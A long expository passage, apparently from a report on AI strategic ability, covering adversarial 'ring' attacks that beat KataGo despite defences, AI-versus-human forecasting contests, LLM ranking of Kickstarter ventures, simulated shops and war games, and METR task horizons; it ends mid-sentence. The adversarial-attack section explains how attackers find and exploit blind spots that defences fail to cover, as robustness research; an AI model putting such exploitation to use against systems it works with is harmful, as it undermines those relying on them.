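In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The new attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions, when a move can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

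The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it had learned to exploit one thing that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the method without computer help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

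### How well the defences held

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version, even when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

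*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, an attacker looked for a weakness in KataGo and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The researchers trained new attackers against each.

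| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker beat the nine-round version 81% of the time when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when it examined 4,096. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been trained on but failed against new variations, mostly rings with a different shape or with different stones inside. These differences are slight to a person, and novices can quickly learn to defend against all the variations.

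Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays copies of itself trains only on the positions those copies create, and a sensible player would rarely try to build a ring. KataGo seems to have learned to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works in normal games but fails on rings. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can exploit, but actual training can produce a superhuman player long before it reaches that equilibrium.

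Not every program trained this way is so easy to exploit. Ataraxos won its Stratego match even though Niemeijer could study it between games. The attackers in the Go studies could also consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, which few real opponents could do. Keeping a system secret would make such weaknesses harder to find, but might not prevent attacks. People have used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs, so a weakness discovered in a public system may also exist in a secret one.

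### Whether a system that learns from defeat would have the same problem

KataGo doesn't learn during or between games, so the same trick can beat it hundreds of times in a row. A person who lost a large ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an opponent is still looking for a weakness, but they didn't test any. A general-purpose AI might also review a lost game, work out what went wrong and write a rule or a small program to check for it.

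The nine rounds of training are a reason for caution. KataGo did learn from its defeats, but it learned to counter each variation without learning what they had in common. A superintelligence would have to generalise from a few losses, as people do. By definition it should be able to, but superhuman play at Go isn't evidence that a system can.

The AI would also have to notice the problem in time. KataGo's confidence gave almost no warning that it was about to lose, and in a war there may be no chance to recover from the first serious defeat. A careful AI could look for its own weaknesses beforehand by training attackers against copies of itself. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, and the next attacker still beat the defences.

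## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of the same real events, and their estimates are later compared with what happened. A forecaster can't be given a handicap, as in chess, or lured into a vulnerable position, as in Go. Many of the questions, such as whether a government will fall or what oil will cost in September, are closer to a strategist's concerns than board games are.

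In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. Their reason was that people are already close to the irreducible error, meaning the error that no forecaster can avoid with the information available. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that better polls would reduce this error. They consider the calculations in forecasting fairly simple, unlike in chess, where huge amounts of computation gave machines a decisive advantage, so they think a trained team with ordinary tools should get almost everything out of that information. If they are right, even a superintelligence could forecast these events only slightly better than such a team.

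### What a score means

The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to each of many events, 80% of which happen, therefore averages a score of 0.16. Even good forecasters score worse on harder questions, so a score means little unless it is compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions or equally hard ones.

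### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of which come from templates and ask how figures such as a share price or the number of violent incidents in a country will change. The other half come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best AI model on this test, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101.

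The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the British start-up Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in the comparison with superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, also well above the usual threshold of 0.05. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference.

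On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement, since many concern one-off events for which little data exists. On the data-series questions, AI had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them in early results.

The comparison rests on limited human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have been settled since. The AI systems answered different, later questions. To allow for differences in difficulty, the institute compares each forecaster with the market price on the same question. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 where the markets scored 0.1003, so they beat the markets by 0.0173. Cassi beat the markets by 0.0220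 on its own questions, which is 0.0047 more. But the superforecasters' advantage could plausibly be anything from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so Cassi's higher rank is hardly evidence that it forecasts better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the whole design. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in. The benefit of teamwork in the tournament that Sotala described was several times the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters. The objection is good, although the median of 39 people's forecasts already captures some of the benefit of a team.

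Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Governments and companies rarely pay for such forecasts. The answer to the Messi question isn't obvious beforehand, though, even if a sports database can settle it afterwards. Good Judgment's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that the questions settled so far lean towards short horizons and data series.

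The institute acknowledges that its 2024 baseline becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

### Fresh opponents

Metaculus, the forecasting site, already runs contests with a current human team. It chooses ten professionals for their records on the site and sets them a sample of the questions that it gives to "bots", the programs that outside developers and Metaculus itself enter. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the two teams with the score

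100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to whatever happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. If a candidate wins after the bots said 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals | Statistically significant? |
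|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

The third column is a rough translation, since some questions ask for a number rather than a yes or no. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring contest, which had 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were slightly ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on the rest, though there were too few questions of each type to draw firm conclusions.

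*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer contest, so two equally good teams would differ by at least the observed margin in most seasons. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Much of Good Judgment's criticism doesn't apply to these contests, because the humans are current, work together and face the same questions as the machines. In July 2026 the company noted with approval that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but this was no longer true after Metaculus published the spring results within the next six weeks.

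The Metaculus Cup is a looser test, open to anyone, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Metaculus users then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 5 September a bot won it, and other bots came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, the questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would infect at least five people who hadn't been aboard. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

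The Cup's entrants weren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and with hundreds of them and so few questions, luck affects who comes first. One of Preseen's systems did well in the spring but was 40th partway through the summer. The Cup also gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news all day. The Cup is good evidence that AI is now among the leaders, but the contests against professionals are a better guide to who is ahead, and they show either a tie or a very slight human lead.

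### How the machines forecast

The leading systems mostly use the same language models as ordinary chatbots, inside a program that guides them through lengthy research. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts from the remaining results, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

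Alexander asked a system from another start-up, FutureSearch, whether colds and similar infections would become half as common in the US by 2040. It divided the work among several agents, which looked into topics such as vaccines for the 200 or more viruses involved and whether people would install air-cleaning equipment. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It put the probability at 7%, while Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement suggests that the machines were doing something like what the expert did, though it doesn't show that any of them are right.

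Breaking a question into steps helps because people often overlook how many things have to go right. If success needs four steps, and each has an even chance once the previous one has worked, the probability of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Combining several forecasts also helps, because their average scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and the gain grows the more they disagree. Suppose one model gives 60% to an event that happens and another gives 90%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The combined forecast can still do worse than the best individual one, as it does here. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten.

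Developers can also test a system on past events. They give it only the information available on some earlier date, ask it to predict what happened next, then change its instructions and ask again. The system can forecast the same election as often as its developers like, starting without the result each time, which a person can't do after learning it. This gives machines some of the practice that they get from self-play in games, although developers can't generate more past events as they can generate more games. They also have to make sure that the underlying model didn't learn the answers in training.

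Start-ups are also looking for better information. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic buys data that most AI models can't access, and that Preseen is trying to score pundits' records to decide which of them to use. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's system worked through results that Ethiopia's election board had published in Amharic.

In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. In all eight pairs, the bot that reasoned more did better, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times. So extra computation does improve forecasts, at least for bots that are still below the best human level. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their comparison with chess, doubt that it keeps doing so above that level.

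An AI that was only as accurate as human superforecasters would still be useful to a planner. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. For the same money, the planner could buy more than a thousand AI forecasts at $8 each, and so examine far more of the ways a plan might go wrong.

### Copying the market

A program could do well on market questions by repeating the market price. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw (1 is the maximum). Good Judgment objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices in a more complicated way.

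Dominus examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions to measure how much forecasters add beyond the market price. The results use ForecastBench's Brier Index, (1 − √B) × 100, where B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | About 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models without the price | 51.5 |
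| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improves the ordinary models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even better by copying it exactly. Of the 527 forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each would pass an ordinary significance test if considered alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and considering them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

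The count of 442 is slightly unfair to the forecasters because it compares their forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the questions. Anyone who copied the older price would therefore appear slightly worse than the market. By the fairer standard in the table, 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did better than copying the price would have, though many of them may have been lucky.

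A forecast can resemble the market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters with the same information should often agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market's 36% seemed about right. But the models did poorly without a price, which matters for anyone who wants to use them in a war or a private negotiation, where there may be no market to consult. Those models were ForecastBench's basic entries, and nobody has published how Cassi would score without prices. Metaculus's contests are reassuring because the bots nearly matched the professionals without seeing their forecasts, although the bots could look up related markets elsewhere.

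Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. The Fed cut rates. One correct call can't show that 100% was a better forecast than 92%, because a cut was likely under either. A long record would be more convincing, but the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year.

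Another possible reason hardly anyone beats the market is that its prices are already nearly as accurate as forecasts can be. Good forecasters would then all end up near the market price, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies. But systems that rely on the price would end up there too, even if much more accurate forecasts were possible.

### Money made on prediction markets

Profits on prediction markets seem to be evidence that some AI systems forecast well. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* in The Straits Times. The Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June 2026 and had made 6% by September.

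Summer's money grew about 55,000-fold. If a million people each started with $35 and made fair bets until they had either lost it all or reached $1.94 million, about 18 of them would succeed by luck. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users, so a few enormous returns would occur even if nobody had any skill. A trader who makes thousands of small bets is much less likely to have succeeded by luck alone than one who doubles the money in each of a dozen or so bets. A full list of Summer's trades, unlike the total return, would help to distinguish skill from luck.

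A program can trade skilfully without forecasting better than the best humans. Suppose a bet costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and the event's real chance is 45%. The average profit is 5 cents, or 12.5% of the stake. A good human forecaster might find one such bet in an afternoon, while a program that is no more accurate could find dozens and place them all before the prices move. Alexander thinks speed and diligence explain much of the bots' success. The trader who made nearly $2 million told him that another seven months wouldn't multiply the money by the same factor, because the easy profits were gone and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

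The opponents are often weak as well. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis of nearly 82,000 accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections. The top 1% took 91% of the profits, and more than half of all the accounts lost money. A forecaster can profit by beating careless gamblers, which is much easier than beating Metaculus's professionals. Profits do show that being fast and tireless can be a large advantage in competition with people, even without greater accuracy. That matters for strategy, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction wasn't about it.

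### The forecasts a strategist needs

Nearly all the tournament questions are about what will happen. A planner usually wants to know what would happen if it took a particular action, and evidence on that kind of forecast is scarce.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the opposition wins the next election. These forecasts are hard to test because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. Someone comparing ten alternative policies will see the result of one at most. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year before its autumn 2026 work, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and still think the top superforecasters are better. According to *Open Thread 461*, a November 2026 post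 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but sales don't measure accuracy.

Causal forecasts are harder. Suppose that crashes are more common after the opposition wins. This may be because a weak economy both helps the opposition win and leads to crashes, in which case voting differently wouldn't prevent one. The admirals' records of attacks they chose to make have the same identification problem. A forecaster can try to allow for other causes by considering each combination of them separately. Ten yes-or-no factors have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is too many to ask a person to consider. An AI could consider them all with a lot of computation, but it would still have to know which ten factors matter.

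Researchers at the institute are measuring causal forecasting with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build and fight for territory over centuries of imagined history. Unlike real history, a saved game can restart from the same point, so the researchers can change only one thing, such as whether a player declares war, and run each version many times. If the player loses the capital in 70 of 100 runs with the war and 40 of 100 without it, declaring war raised the risk by about 30 percentage points. The researchers can then compare an AI's forecast of the effect with that figure.

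Freeciv is far simpler than the world, so a good score there wouldn't show that an AI can foresee the effects of a real war. The researchers have the narrower aim of learning how much less accurate an AI is on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. That gap might be similar outside the game, but nobody has checked.

Long-range AI forecasts remain untested because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a human forecaster who works at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people probably still have the advantage over periods of years. *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to compete with people in a slightly longer-range contest, covering events up to the end of 2027. Metaculus will publish its own AI forecasts for every question. To test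 longer periods without waiting, researchers would need a model with no knowledge of events after some past date, which they could question about the following decades.

Both kinds of forecaster also have trouble with developments that have no good precedent. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in previous years too. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. Someone planning ten years ahead would face many such questions.

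### What would settle the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, and by the end of 2026 it hadn't. But parity doesn't confirm their explanation, because a system on its way to surpassing people would also have to match them first.

To refute this, AI would have to clearly beat fresh human teams, working together and updating their forecasts, on geopolitical questions in several successive contests. Metaculus's contests are nearly sensitive enough to show this. With about 99 questions and as much variation as in spring 2026, a lead of 3.6 points would be statistically significant. That is roughly the difference between giving 70% and 72.6% to the things that happen. Alexander guessed earlier that the best possible AI would give 54–62% to future events that a market puts at 50%. That would be a lead of about 8 to 22 points on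 such questions, and a smaller one on questions that are nearly settled. If a lead that large is possible and AI achieves even half of it, a season or two of contests should be enough to show it.

The prediction is harder to confirm, because that means ruling out even a modest AI lead. Measuring the difference to within one point either way would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen seasons like the spring one. The bots' score hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, which is consistent with their having reached a limit, but two seasons are far too few to tell. Alexander, who thinks the prediction is an excellent test, expects it to be decided by about mid-2028. Narayanan and Kapoor will have a strong case if AI forecasts stop improving once they match those of the best people, while the underlying models keep improving at other tasks.

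Their prediction covers elections and similar events, but most contests also include sport, science and share prices. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is closer to the subject, and compares forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of experts and the Metaculus community. But it has expert forecasts for only six of the events, which is too few to show which of these evenly matched forecasters are more accurate.

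The organisers must also decide which tools the humans may use. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording allows "simple automated tools", yet they also count AI among the tools that make people intelligent. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* likewise favours combining superforecasters with AI over choosing between them. If the human team may consult the system it is competing against, it can copy that system's forecast and draw, so no result could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. A fair test would allow spreadsheets, polling averages and search engines, but no AI that makes forecasts.

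*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they turned out to be right about irreducible error. If AI forecasting plateaus at the human level because elections can't be predicted any better, that would be a poor reason to expect the same limit in designing a weapon or running a company.

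## Tests in business, simulated conflict and long tasks

Running a company takes decisions as well as forecasts. A manager who is told that a new product has a 60% chance of selling well still has to decide whether to make it, how many to order and what to do when a rival cuts its price. Researchers have tested AI on choices between investments, on simulated shops and wars, and on technical work that would take a person hours or days.

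### Thirty ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* describes a contest between language models and people to judge investments before the outcomes were known. In autumn 2025 the management researchers Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund products that aren't on sale yet. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarised each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and how much it had raised so far. Models and people worked from the same summaries, and the researchers posted all the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

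Nineteen language models compared the projects two at a time and predicted which would raise more money. Each model made 870 comparisons (30 × 29), seeing every pair in both orders, and its ranking was based on how many of its 58 comparisons each project won. The researchers also paid 346 managers to make three comparisons each, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors, who were current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital, each ranked all 30 projects from paper printouts, on camera and without AI or the internet.

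The researchers scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the actual order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted place and its actual one. ρ is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for guessing. The table's third column gives the typical size of d (its root mean square), calculated from ρ.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical miss | Pairs in the right order |
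|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 12 places | 50% |

Most versions of GPT-5 also did well, scoring between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was probably not luck. But some leading models did poorly, with Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom of the 19. A small version of Google's Gemma beat one several times its size. Models with high scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to rank the projects better, while scores on a test of broad knowledge were a poor predictor of how well models ranked them.

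### What thirty projects can support

Thirty projects are enough to show that the best models beat the managers (p = 0.001 for Gemini's lead). Gemini's lead over the best investor falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063), and the sample of projects is far too small to rank the leading models against one another. Three investors are a small sample of the profession, and Csaszar and colleagues point out that nobody knows who the world's best judge of strategy is, whereas everyone knew in 1997 that Kasparov was the best chess player.

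Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also tends to overstate that model's ability. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 newer projects and no human forecasters, Gemini's correlation fell to about 0.63, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored about 0.69. The leading models still did well, even though the second test was harder. Nearly a third of its projects raised less than $100, and ranking those is close to guesswork.

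The managers' score comes from a ranking that pools 346 people's partial views of the projects. Together they made about 1,040 comparisons, an average of about three each, so each pair of projects got only two or three human judgements.

The investors had a different disadvantage, because they had to rank a whole list at once. The researchers consider that method error-prone, so they gave the models a tournament instead. At two minutes per comparison, the tournament's 870 comparisons would have taken each investor 29 hours, but a shorter tournament would have made the test of judgement fairer. Still, a company choosing investments could have a model make all 870 comparisons, so part of this unfairness reflects a real advantage of machines.

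An investor also cares more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures. The managers' five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five and 19% for a random five. Eleven models also passed 83%, and everyone else scored 50% or less. The gap is wide because two projects, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's money. The result therefore depends mostly on picking those two, and the managers did about as well as the leading models.

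Adding human judgement to the best model made its ranking worse. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 alone and 0.67 when combined with the best investor's. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a company that gives people the final say over a better judge may only add their errors. The combined ranking still beat the midpoint of the two scores, about 0.60, so the investor probably noticed something that Gemini had missed. Weighting a much weaker forecaster equally is a crude way to use that knowledge, and the investor never saw the model's reasoning or could correct it. The drop of 0.07 may also be partly chance, since a gain of 0.03 from combining Gemini with a version of GPT-5 was not significant.

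### Whether strategy is pattern recognition

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* presents the case against its own conclusion at some length. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger argue that a breakthrough strategy starts from a new theory of what could work. A model learns from what people have already written, so it has little to learn from before the strategy succeeds.

A second objection goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from situations in which nobody can know the probabilities. Many strategic decisions are of the second kind, partly because the outcome depends on the company's own later actions. The third objection is that good managers rely on knowledge they picked up by working with particular people in particular places and have never put into words.

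Csaszar and colleagues accept that their tournament hardly tests any of this. The models worked from tidy summaries and chose between ventures that other people had invented. Thousands of small buyers decided the outcome, and the results came within weeks. The researchers conclude that AI is better at evaluating options under these conditions, but leave open whether it can devise a strategy.

Knight's objection applies to people too, because a manager can't know the probabilities either. The argument about new theories is stronger, but it may matter less for a machine that judges plans well. If a model can generate a thousand rough plans and reliably pick out the best few, most of the thousand can be useless. The tournament is weak evidence that a model can pick out the best plans, because the 30 projects were ideas that somebody had already thought worth launching, and a model's own thousand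 plans might include tempting mistakes that no founder would make.

### Running a simulated shop

In a business, each decision changes the situation for the next one, whereas a choice between two ventures ends once the model has answered. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The model orders products from suppliers by email, sends a second AI program to restock the machine, and pays regular fees. No single step is difficult, so the test mainly measures whether the model can keep acting sensibly for a long time.

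In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed its orders well. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its instructions to restock failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails warning of imminent business failure, and announced it was closing the business. The simulation had no option to close the business and kept charging fees. The model then sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges.

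A patient person would have waited another day for the delivery. The model treated its mistaken belief as fact and based every later decision on it. Even rare errors like this are serious over a long period. If a model has a 1% chance each day of making an unrecoverable mistake, it has only a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. Cutting the daily risk to 0.1% raises that to 69%, so a small improvement in reliability can look like a sudden leap in the ability to run a business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, and its worst run is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would go wrong now.

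Researchers have since built larger simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year. *AutoVend* examines how well models handle individual vending sites, and how their performance changes over time and with the size of the operation.

Most of these tests score a model mainly by how much money it ends up with. It is hard to tell from that total why one model did better than another, so some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. The total also depends on rules that the designers wrote, so a model that learns how the simulated customers respond to prices may have learned much less about real customers.

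Researchers have also compared language models with people in simpler business simulations. According to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Allen and McDonald (2026) found that the models outperformed human decision-makers in stylised strategy exercises. Those exercises had well-defined payoffs, like a board game, whereas a company entering a new market has to find out what its options are worth.

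### A war game with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with expert human players in a war game simulating a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves, and teams could choose from 21 actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

The models also differed from one another, and their behaviour depended on how the researchers asked. Whether a model wrote out a discussion among the members of a team before giving the team's decision, or named the actions directly, affected both how many actions it chose and how aggressive they were. The written discussions were unconvincing because the imagined players hardly responded to each other.

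But agreement with experts doesn't measure skill. The experts may have been wrong on some of the actions where the models disagreed with them, and both may have been wrong where they agreed. Earlier research on start-ups had the same problem. A model's ratings of pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists, but Csaszar and colleagues note that the two could share the same biases. They could check predictions in the Kickstarter tournament because the projects went on to raise money or fail. The war game had no real outcome to compare against, so nobody can say whether the models or the experts would have done better.

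The study tested models from early 2024, so its details are weak evidence about current ones, but its difficulty with scoring remains. To learn whether a model is a better commander than an expert, researchers would have to have the two play each other many times, under rules realistic enough for a win to be evidence of skill at real command.

### Task time horizons

Most tests of long tasks have answers that a computer can check, which makes scoring much easier. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. It measures a model's task time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

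*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains the method. METR assembled 170 tasks in software and research, and estimated how long each would take a person who knew the field but not the particular project. It then gave the tasks to 12 models. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a simple curve describes the decline:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's task time horizon, and β sets how steeply P falls as t grows. When t equals h, P is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and a 20% chance on tasks that take 108 hours.

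By November 2026, the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The individual estimates are rough because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for one model in early 2026.

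A long task time horizon is not the same as a long planning horizon. A programming task that takes a person 27 hours may take an AI an hour or two, and it need not concern the future. A committee might decide in a few days to build an aircraft carrier, but that decision commits a navy for decades. METR's figures are good evidence that models can organise many steps towards a goal, which is part of planning, but they don't measure whether a model can foresee what the world will be like when the plan is complete.

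Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases a critique on METR's own list of several ways in which its original tasks were easier than real work. A computer could score every task, and none involved competing or cooperating with other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalised mistakes. The difficulties that these tasks mostly left out are central to a strategist's work.

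The November update added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggests that these weak results stem from how models are trained. Developers have models attempt problems and reward success, which works well for code and mathematics but is harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

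Models may also get less out of extra time than people do. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had been competing since 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, for each 1% improvement. The two best models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1% and 1.5%, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. The models were better value than people only on budgets below about $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain and newer models might do better, but the results are a reason not to assume that a machine with 27 years to think would use that time as well as a person would.

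### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR chose its tasks partly because they were easy to score. Companies have begun to report how AI does on the tasks their staff actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

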